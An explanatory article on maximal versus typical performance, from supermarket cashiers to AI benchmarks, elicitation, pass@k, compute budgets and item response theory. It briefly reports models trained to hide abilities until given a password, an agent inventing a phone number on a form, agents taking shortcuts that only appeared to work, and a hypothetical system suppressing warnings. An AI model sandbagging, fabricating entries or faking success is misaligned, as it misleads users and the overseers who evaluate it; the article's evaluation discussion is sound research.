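# Measuring the best an AI system can do, and why this does not predict what it will do in use

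## What is the difference between maximal and typical performance?

Maximal performance is how well a person or system does when conditions are arranged to help it do its best. Typical performance is how well it usually does under ordinary conditions. Psychologists have distinguished the two since the middle of the twentieth century, largely because employers hire people using tests of what they can do, which may differ from how they usually work once hired. The distinction now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). When a laboratory reports the share of hard problems its AI system can solve, the figure usually comes from a test of maximal performance, in which evaluators looked for good instructions, supplied tools and allowed plenty of computing time. People who later use the system get its typical performance.

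Suppose an observer with a stopwatch asks a supermarket cashier to scan a trolley of goods as fast and as accurately as possible during a five-minute test. The till also logs every item the cashier scans in a month, including those scanned on tired evenings or while customers are chatting. Both records give a speed in items per minute. The manager can use the stopwatch result to see how fast the cashier can work, but needs the log to plan for the queues in December.

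Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist who wrote a standard textbook on testing, distinguished tests of maximum performance from tests of typical performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes his account. Ability tests measure maximum performance, and the tester encourages candidates to earn the best score they can. Tests of typical performance investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". In Cronbach's example, most applicants can be polite through an interview, but the employer wants to know whether the new employee stays polite on a working day, when she is not on her best behaviour.

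Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli (1988) extended this distinction from tests to job performance. They called performance maximal when workers know someone is evaluating them, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough period to keep their attention on the task. They called it typical when workers are largely unaware of any evaluation, nobody has asked them for special effort, and the record covers a long period. Sackett and his co-authors treated these as the ends of a continuum, so one measurement can only be more or less maximal than another.

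They also compared the speed and accuracy of cashiers under maximal and typical conditions, using two samples (635 and 735 people) from 12 supermarket chains. The correlations between the two were low. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that a cashier's timed result predicted the everyday result exactly, and 0 that it was no guide at all. The low correlations do not show that the two kinds of performance are unrelated. A later meta-analysis, which pooled the research available by then, put the correlation at .42. This means that about 18% (.42 squared) of the variation between people in one measure goes along with variation in the other. The .42 is an average, and the strength of the relationship varied with the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the setting.

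### Ability and motivation

Sackett and his co-authors offered an explanation for why the same people, doing the same work, rank differently under maximal and typical conditions. They started from the common view that performance takes both ability and motivation, where motivation covers the choice to work on the task, the effort a person puts in, and how long the person keeps it up. Maximal conditions raise all three. A worker who is being watched can hardly do something else, she has agreed to try hard, and the session ends before she tires. If everyone's motivation is close to its ceiling, it differs little between people and can't explain much of the difference in their performance. Most of the remaining difference comes from ability. Over an ordinary month motivation varies freely, so both ability and motivation should help explain why some people perform better than others.

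Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this reasoning. Their 138 participants, mostly psychology students, spent an hour and a half looking up prices in the online catalogues of two computer retailers, a task the researchers chose because it was easy to learn and soon became tiresome. They worked alone, with access to games and the open internet, while software logged every action. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, said "just checking", watched for five minutes and left. Participants spent about 70% of their time on the task before the visit, 82% during it and 59% after it. Participants found 0.65 correct prices per minute before the visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 after it, so observation raised their speed by a quarter to a third.

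As the theory implies, the share of time a person spent on the task correlated less strongly with performance under observation (.41) than in the two unobserved stretches (.59 and .55), while scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated more strongly (.50, up from .33 and .25). Motivation still mattered under observation, where time on task was the second-best predictor of performance, after the efficiency of a person's search strategy. Klehe and Anderson concluded that a pure measure of ability may be hard to obtain even under maximal conditions. They also noticed that participants searched a little less efficiently with the experimenter in the room than they did later on their own, perhaps because of distraction or nerves, which suggests that conditions designed to bring out a person's best performance can also hinder it.

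Klehe and Latham compared maximal and typical performance over longer periods in a field study of 167 MBA students, whose fellow students rated them on the same teamwork behaviours in two settings. For maximal performance, the setting was a five-day project in which the students knew that the ratings would count towards their grade. For typical performance, it was a study group that had met for four months without knowing that its members would be rated. The researchers measured ability with tests of teamwork knowledge and practical judgement, and motivation with interview questions about past choices and future intentions, which only 79 of the students answered. In their statistical model, ability and motivation predicted typical performance with similar weights (.29 and .33), while only ability predicted maximal performance (.65).

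These results fit the theory almost entirely, with one exception. General mental ability, measured by the students' scores on the GMAT admission test, correlated .20 with typical performance and .12 with maximal performance, whereas the theory predicts a higher correlation with maximal performance. With 167 people, a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the meta-analysis did find ability more strongly related to maximal performance. Still, support for the theory is uneven. The ratings did not vary significantly less in the five-day project, as they should have if motivation had stopped varying, and Klehe and Latham mention another laboratory experiment in which people performed no better under maximal conditions than under typical ones. The evidence for a distinction between the two kinds of performance is stronger than the evidence that ability and motivation explain it.

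### How well ability tests predict performance at work

Employers seldom have two records of the same task. They have a test score from before the hire and a later judgement of how the employee has worked out. For two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between the two was .51 for tests of general mental ability, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this figure and many others like it were too high, typically by .10 to .20, and revised the figure for ability tests to .31.

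The argument is about a statistical correction. Employers do not hire at random, so the people in a study often have more similar test scores than the people who applied. This narrowing, or range restriction, makes the observed correlation smaller than it would be among all applicants. Researchers correct for it with a ratio U, the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired:

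corrected *r* = *U r* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, U is about 1.67, and an observed correlation of .20 is corrected to .32. But in many studies, researchers tested people the employer had already hired by another method, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that interview results correlate with test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculated that, unless selection is extremely strict, the spread would rarely fall below 90% of its original size. U is then at most about 1.1, and .20 is corrected only to .22. Earlier meta-analyses had taken the large correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing employees too.

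Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, objected that this reasoning replaces data with an assumption. About 88% of the studies behind the revised figure for ability tests used a single United States Employment Service test battery, and the battery's manual reports the spread of scores in every sample. Hunter had used those numbers, which showed strong restriction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, a commentary from the same side, adds that the spread of ability scores in such studies averages about 70% of the unrestricted spread, compared with about 90% for personality measures. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) made a related criticism in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favour correction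 wherever the necessary information exists, that most primary studies do not say how the employer selected the workers, and that settings with severe restriction are uncommon.

Newer data point to a lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a correlation of .16 before correction and .22 after. Ones and Viswesvaran questioned an earlier collection of studies from the same period, because contrary findings may have been easier to publish once most researchers agreed that ability tests work. Steel and Fariborzi's *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability* (2024) seems to partly reconcile the two sides. They examined 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep fall over time, which they attribute to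 rising education. Employers now ask for degrees, so the applicants for a given job already resemble one another in ability, and in about three quarters of cases the correction has become minimal. If so, the large corrections may have been more accurate for the old data than they are for today's labour market. The dispute continues with *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, who include Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran.

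The dispute over these correlations matters less than it may seem for the gap between maximal and typical performance, because even the highest estimate leaves most of the variation in job performance unexplained. A correlation of .51 accounts for 26% of that variation, one of .31 for about 10%, and one of .22 for about 5%. All three figures may also overstate a little how well the tests predict typical performance, because studies of job performance commonly rely on supervisors' ratings, and people tend to work harder when a supervisor is watching. Klehe and Anderson report that in the 1988 supermarket study, supervisors' ratings followed the cashiers' maximal speed and accuracy more closely than their typical speed and accuracy.

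How close a test is to the actual job seems to matter at least as much for prediction as whether it measures typical or maximal performance. In the revised ranking, as summarised by SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, structured interviews come first at .42. Klehe and Latham class such interviews as tests of typical performance, because the interviewer asks what candidates did, or would do, in a given situation. This gives some support to the idea that measures of typical performance predict better, but tests of job knowledge, which plainly measure maximal performance, come next at .40, well above general ability.

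### Maximal capacity in AI systems

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define artificial intelligence by maximal performance, as the "maximal capacity of an artificial system to successfully achieve a novel goal" by means of computational algorithms. They based this on a parallel definition of human intelligence that deliberately excludes how intelligently a person usually behaves. Some people score high on formal tests but make little use of the ability from day to day, and measured intelligence correlates at only about .45 with people's usual inclination toward demanding thought. Maynard Goff and Phillip Ackerman, however, argued in 1992 that separating intellectual performance from motivation is neither practical nor desirable, and proposed measuring typical intelligence too.

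For testing, Gignac and Szodorai restate their definition of intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete a novel standardised task with veridical scoring. A task is novel if the system has not met it before; they treat success on practised material as evidence of achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. A task is standardised if every test-taker works under the same instructions and procedures, and scoring is veridical if it is based on answers that experts agree are correct. Under this definition, a system that can solve a problem is not less intelligent because it rarely does so for its users.

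The human findings apply only partly to AI. Psychologists attribute the gap in people mainly to motivation. With an AI system, the wording of a request or a missing tool can open a gap on its own, and the .42 is not a suitable estimate for machines. Reports on AI still need to say which kind of performance a number describes, which requires keeping a few terms distinct. An invented example can illustrate all of them.

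Suppose a company that sells accounting software wants an AI system to repair the faults its customers report. The core of the system is a *model*, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. To compare models, the engineers consult a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It contains 200 old faults from other programs, and a repair counts if the program then passes hidden checks. A model by itself cannot open a file or run a program, so the evaluators wrap it in a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, a memory and the chance to try again after an error. With a good scaffold, careful instructions and plenty of computing power, the system repairs 160 of the 200 faults.

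The evaluators observed maximal performance, which was 160 faults out of 200. From this they infer *capability*, which is what the system would succeed at if someone set it to the task under favourable conditions. This inference can be too low or too high. Drawing out a system's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, takes skill, and another scaffold might have brought the count to 175. Or the model may have been trained on some of the 200 faults and their solutions, in which case the 160 overstates what it can do with new ones.

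*Propensity* is a system's tendency to behave one way rather than another when it could do either. Faced with a wrong total, the model might be able either to find the cause or to suppress the warning so that the customer stops complaining. A benchmark that counts only successful repairs doesn't measure which of these the model tends to do, and a highly capable system can have either tendency.

*Deployed behaviour* is what the system does for its real users, with their prompts, tools and safeguards. At the accounting company, customers write reports like "totals look off". The company allows one attempt per fault to save money, and a safeguard keeps the system out of the payroll files. In its first months, the system repairs 90 of 200 reported faults and suppresses the warning in a dozen more. The repairs show its typical performance, while the suppressed warnings show its propensity under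 these conditions.

The company cannot attribute the whole difference between 160 and 90 to working conditions, because its customers' faults differ from the benchmark's and may be harder. Sackett raised the same problem in research on people. In a 2007 review, which Klehe and Latham quote, he asked for maximal and typical measures of the same kind of performance, at the same level of detail and the same point in time, and found that field studies generally failed to provide them. The company could come closer to this than most employers can by running the same set of faults twice, once with the evaluators' scaffold and budget and once with its own.

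## What counts as an AI system's best, and how is it drawn out?

Sackett and his co-authors called performance maximal partly because the worker had accepted an instruction to do her best. The engineers at the accounting company can put the same instruction into a prompt, but it is much less clear what would count as the model accepting it. A cashier who scans slowly on an ordinary day could try harder. But when a model repairs a fault after one wording of a request and fails after another, nobody has shown that it tried harder when it succeeded.

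### What it means for a model to try

According to the conditional analysis, a long-standing philosophical account of ability, a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this to machine learning. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", with quotation marks because they do not treat today's language models as agents. They count only the trained network as the model. The rule for picking the next word, the hidden instructions a company adds, the content filters and the tools are all background conditions, which an evaluator can change without changing the model. This suggests that, for an evaluator's purposes, a model tries when the background conditions direct its processing at the task, so looking for a better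 prompt is a way of getting it to try.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses Keith Lehrer's well-known objection to the conditional analysis of ability. A person with a pathological aversion to red sweets would succeed in taking one if she tried, but her aversion stops her from trying, so it seems wrong to say she can take one. Similarly, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may have everything it needs to write working malware and still decline every time. Whether it "can" write the malware depends on who is asking. An ordinary customer may never get past the refusal, while someone who has stolen the model could remove the refusal with a little further training.

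In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) define capabilities without referring to trying. They describe them as dispositions, which are properties defined by what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough, and an engineer can measure its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. Similarly, they want evaluators to hold an AI system fixed, vary a feature of the task and record how the chance of success changes. They write the probability of a behaviour *v* as *p*(*v* | π, θ), where π stands for the properties of the situation, which for arithmetic might include the number of digits, and θ stands for the lasting properties of the system.

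The same formula covers propensities. Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, but capabilities vary with the demands of the task and propensities vary with incentives. At the accounting company, the number of files an error runs through is a demand, and a customer's threat to cancel is an incentive. A test of capability should vary the number of files and keep the threats constant.

A benchmark score such as 160 out of 200 is an average over the benchmark's particular mix of easy and hard faults. Voudouris and colleagues think this falls well short of measurement, though they admit that nobody yet knows which features of a maths problem or a hacking task make it hard for a language model. Until someone does, evaluators can at least report the prompt, tools and time limit they chose, because these are also part of π and a system's best depends on them.

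### When the test gets in the way

Noam Chomsky distinguished linguistic competence from performance in 1965, and the distinction has since spread through cognitive science. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. They define competence, which is close to capability, as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. They argue that people who study language models readily suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but seldom consider that it may have failed despite having it.

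Lewis and Mitchell gave language models letter puzzles (if ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?) and found that performance fell when they shuffled the alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count letter positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a program to do it. If so, counting was an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

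Too little computation can have a similar effect. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. The model favoured "jars" when it had few internal processing steps, but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", when it had more. Other failures start inside the network. A model trained on clock arithmetic can already contain a general method of addition while answers it memorised earlier in training still interfere with its output, and a better prompt may not help.

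Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of incidental demands on models of that period. To test grammar, for example, they either asked the model which of two sentences was correct or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models did better in the formats with fewer incidental demands, and the gap was widest for models that were smaller or had less training. Similarly, children often understand a form of words before they can produce it. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate progress, because part of a larger model's gain over a smaller one may come from coping better with the format.

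*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes a more direct check for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Evaluators measure how often a model succeeds at a task without help, then when given correct results from the earlier steps, and then when given false ones. The accounting company could do something similar by telling the model which file contains the fault. If the repair rate rose from 45% to 80%, most of the original failures would have come from not finding the file.

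A system's defender can excuse any failure by calling it incidental. Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Whether it is independent depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. For example, an inability to count may be incidental in a test of analogical reasoning, but it is a real failure in an accounting program.

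### Elicitation step by step

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, aims to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, without the evaluator having to make all of those improvements. It gives several reasons for not evaluating the model only as it comes: users of a popular model will try many approaches between them, a thief or a laboratory employee could retrain it, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail a particular test.

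Evaluators usually begin with the prompt. They check that the software hasn't cut off part of the instructions, state today's date and explain how the tools work. They also reword ambiguous instructions and ask the model to break the task into parts. How much credit a lucky wording deserves is debatable. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance over a range of prompts, and requires that performance to hold up under small changes of wording. By this definition, a model that succeeds only when given one odd phrase lacks the capability, but an evaluator looking for its best performance would still want to know about that phrase.

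Worked examples in the prompt can greatly improve a model's performance. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

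Evaluators then give the model tools and a scaffold. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason in steps, type commands into a computer and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long for it to take in at once. Evaluators also set a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and choose how much the model reasons before it answers. A larger budget helps only if the system uses it. METR mentions agents (models that act over many steps in a scaffold) that submit unchecked answers with plenty of tokens left. A scaffold can often correct this by displaying the remaining budget and reminding the model to check its answer.

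Refusals need separate treatment. A model may decline a task on ethical grounds, wrongly say that it cannot use the internet, or do part of a job and suggest that someone else finish it. METR treats all of these as failures to fix, because they reveal little about what the model could do. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI laboratories, recommends that they give outside evaluators a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse and has no safeguards active while it runs.

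Unlike all these steps, fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the network itself. *The Elicitation Game* compared methods on models trained to hide an ability until given a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompts recovered the ability, but steering, which adjusts the network's internal signals as it runs, did not. On a coding task, where the ability was hidden in a way that was harder to undo, only fine-tuning worked. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

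But enough training can teach a model something new. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompts or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require explicit training. By that standard the hidden coding ability was absent, even though the researchers had locked it themselves. METR's rule seems more workable, and counts a failure as spurious if a relatively small amount of training or scaffold work fixes it and the fix carries over to nearly all other tasks. Teaching a model to use the command line properly meets this standard, unlike training it on the test solutions.

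METR separates spurious failures from real ones, which have no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. It also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but an agent told to hurry may make mistakes on a short one. Sorting failures this way requires reading the records of failed runs, which takes time. METR hopes a small, experienced team could complete the whole procedure within a month.

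### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

A prompt that engineers have tuned on 50 faults will probably work better on those 50 than on the next 50. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published advice on this problem in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* calls tuning and scoring on the same items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends dividing a benchmark into separate sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Nobody should look at the evaluation set until the tuning is finished.

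The accounting company might use 4 of its 200 old faults to explore and 146 to tune, and keep 50 for the final test. If the system then repairs 40 of the 50, the score is still 80%, but with so few faults the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The Network notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages, so a company with 5,000 faults could use a much smaller share for tuning.

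METR uses the same basic procedure. It tunes the elicitation on development tasks, then runs the system on test tasks with a fixed token budget and number of runs. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the elicitation has overfitted, meaning that it has adapted to peculiarities of the development tasks.

METR is more permissive about changes once a test has begun. If a run fails for a spurious reason, the evaluator may fix the cause and run the task again, patch the problem and continue, or count the run as a success. This makes sense if the main worry is missing a dangerous ability, but it gives evaluators considerable discretion. METR limits that discretion by having evaluators explain every run they count as a failure, so that an outsider can check the explanations against the records. It also warns that exclusions and repeat runs should not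 lower the total score, since a lower score would suggest an attempt to make the model look weaker. It has no equally firm rule against inflating the score. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment.

### Several attempts, and the question of luck

Letting a system attempt a task several times is one of the simplest ways to raise its score. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Running exactly *k* attempts would give a noisy answer, so evaluators run a larger number, *n*, count the successes, *c*, and calculate how many of the possible groups of *k* runs contain a success:

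pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, and C(*n*−*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed.

Suppose the accounting system repairs a fault in 2 runs out of 10. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For five attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The estimate for a single fault is rough, because one success in ten would have given a pass@5 of 50%, and three would have given 92%. But the formula is correct on average, so these errors tend to cancel over a large set of faults.

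It is harder to settle whether 20% or 78% better describes the system's best. Sackett treats maximal performance as what a worker can produce on demand, and a repair that appears in one run out of five does not seem to qualify. One concern is that repeated guessing can also produce a high score. Someone who picks at random among four answers is right 25% of the time but has a pass@10 of 94%. Random typing almost never produces a working repair, however, so a system that repairs a fault one time in five has shown some skill, even if that skill is unreliable.

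It also matters whether anyone can tell which attempt succeeded. If the company has an automatic check for each repair, it can run the system five times and keep whatever passes. The model, the check and the extra attempts together then produce a successful repair about 78% of the time. Without a check, the company has to pick one of the five results blindly, and the success rate falls back to 20%. pass@*k* therefore seems misleading as a measure of maximal performance unless a reliable check exists.

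How many failures are acceptable depends on what the system is used for. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when they are relevant to the threat. For example, a hacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead requires a minimum chance of success, δ, to distinguish stable capability from "lucky guesses". Evaluators still have to choose δ, which would be far higher for payroll work than for hacking.

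### How scores change with the computing budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores depend on inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. The main experiment, published in June 2026, covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same scaffold on five benchmarks, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run.

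When the record of a run grew too long, the software replaced older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the run ended early if the answers began to repeat. Each model had ten runs at each task. In five of them, it received a message saying whether each submission was correct or, on the benchmark with graded marks, giving its score. In the other five, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer.

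The researchers plotted performance against the number of tokens used. The curves never fall, because each run is scored by its best submission so far, even if the model later replaces it with a worse one. If a curve is still climbing at the end, the test stopped before the system reached its best under that set-up. The table gives averages for the six models. Its last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any succeeds.

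| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget (points) | One long run → ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 62.5% → 65.3% |
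| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 50.1% → 78.4% |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Still, the usual token budgets clearly understate performance a good deal on some benchmarks and very little on others. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens. So were all ten models on an earlier set of 71 hacking challenges, whose results the researchers reanalysed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A small fixed budget can therefore make a new model look closer in ability to its predecessor than it is.

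Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9 when it did not. Programmers often have tests that provide such feedback, but a person with a hard question about ancient history usually has nobody to tell them that an answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last submission, which is closer to what a user would see. Scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

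To exclude lucky successes, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solved it. If a model had a 5% chance of finding the answer by luck in each run, it would solve the task at least once in five runs 23% of the time, but at least twice only 2% of the time. The two-run requirement is less effective when one run can contain hundreds of submissions with feedback on each. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which prevents the easiest way to exploit repeated submissions.

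By this measure, newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark analysed, and they gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. No single way of using the budget brings out every model's best, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the whole curve and the rules that produced it. They call their results conservative because they used one simple scaffold throughout.

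### Open-world evaluations

A large budget does not help with obstacles that a benchmark leaves out, such as official forms and other people's deadlines. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent one long task in the real world, helping it past obstacles that have little to do with the ability being tested, and closely studying the record of what it did. They have started a project, CRUX, to do this regularly. In its first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

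The researchers were more interested in the bureaucracy around the programming than in the programming itself. This bureaucracy included security certificates, a published privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. Preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50, and two dry runs exposed faults in the set-up. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

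The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of login details the researchers had given it and had to ask for help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form when it could have asked for a real one, and the researchers found out only by reading the logs. The app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing, but the agent's screenshot for the store had visible formatting errors.

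Kapoor and colleagues look for best-case performance partly because averages are expensive to measure. An average requires many tasks, and few evaluators can afford hundreds at $1,000 each, let alone at the $20,000 that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini spent having Claude build a C compiler. Kapoor and colleagues also want to give early warning, because something an agent can do today only with generous support may soon be cheap and common. App store operators, for example, would want to know before thousands of automated submissions arrive, and the researchers told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

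This was a single run, and one success shows little about how often the agent would succeed, since even an agent with a 5% chance of success could succeed on its first try. Kapoor and colleagues accept this objection. They present such results as evidence that something is feasible, warn against using them to rank agents, and recommend also reporting pass@*k* or success per dollar where evaluators can afford the extra runs.

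Human help is harder to deal with. People stepped in five times during the app experiment. The researchers attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to the infrastructure and only one, over the lost login details, to the agent. They acknowledge that blaming the infrastructure for a crash of OpenClaw was a judgement call. Kapoor and colleagues describe another experiment, in which two coding agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when they worked alone, resorting to shortcuts that only appeared to solve the problem, but one succeeded with human guidance. The agent and its guide share the credit for that success, and readers can judge the agent's share only if the evaluators record each intervention and the reason for it.

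The invented phone number raises a different issue, because the agent could have asked for the real one, as it had asked about the login details. Inventing a number instead is evidence about its propensities. The researchers had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help. They wanted it to know which requests were acceptable and not hold back from making them. They now suspect that this instruction may have encouraged it to make up the number.

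## How are test results turned into an estimate of ability?

A test produces a list of tasks, each marked as a success or failure. Most evaluators then report the share of successes, such as the accounting system's 160 repairs out of 200. That 80% depends on which faults the engineers chose as well as on the system's ability. Suppose the system repaired 15 of the 50 hardest faults. If the engineers had left those 50 out, it would have scored 145 out of 150, or 97%, without being any better at repairing software.

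Educational testers have the same problem when pupils sit different exams but need comparable marks. They address it mainly with item response theory, a family of statistical models that separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of each item (a question or task). Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points to this theory as an example for AI evaluation, where a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds or how its abilities carry over to other tasks.

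### Ability and difficulty on one scale

In the two-parameter version of the theory, the chance of success on an item is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. The slope *a*, which psychometricians call discrimination, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

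If a system has an ability of 1 and the items have a slope of 1, the formula gives σ(1) ≈ 73% on an item of difficulty 0, σ(0) = 50% on an item of difficulty 1, and σ(−1) ≈ 27% on an item of difficulty 2. The system would therefore score about 73% on a benchmark of the easiest items and 27% on one of the hardest, even though its ability is 1 in both cases. With a slope of 2, the three figures would be 88%, 50% and 12%, so steeper items separate weaker systems from stronger ones more clearly.

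Evaluators don't know the difficulties in advance, so they estimate them from the same results as the abilities. Suppose all slopes are 1, and model A attempts a set of easy faults and a set of hard ones, while model B attempts only the easy ones. Model A repairs 73% of the easy faults and 27% of the hard ones. By the formula, its ability is one point above the difficulty of the easy set and one point below that of the hard set, so the two sets are two points apart. Model B repairs half of the easy faults, so its ability equals their difficulty. Its predicted success rate on the hard faults, which it has never attempted, is therefore σ(−2), or about 12%. This prediction is possible because A's results link the two sets. In the same way, a school can compare pupils who sat different exams if some pupils sat both.

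Real results are noisy and rarely fit together exactly, so software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed results most probable. It calculates the probability of the results by multiplying *P* for each success and 1 − *P* for each failure.

The test results don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so someone has to choose them by convention, as Celsius did for temperature. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. A system that succeeds on every item has no finite estimate, because a higher ability would always fit its perfect record a little better.

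### Adaptive testing

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that a bad model and a terrible one may both score 0% on a hard benchmark, and a good model and an excellent one may both score 100% on an easy one. A benchmark therefore separates only the models that score between these extremes, and models improve so quickly that they soon move out of that range.

Item response theory measures how much information an item gives about a system's ability. In the two-parameter model, this is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's slope and *P* is the system's chance of solving it. It is greatest when *P* is 50%. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that information is the inverse of the squared standard error, so more information means a more precise estimate of ability. With a slope of 1, an item that the system has a 50% chance of solving gives 0.25 units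 of information, and an item with a 95% chance gives 0.0475. A hundred of the 50% items would give an estimate of ability with a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same standard error with the 95% items would take more than 500 of them.

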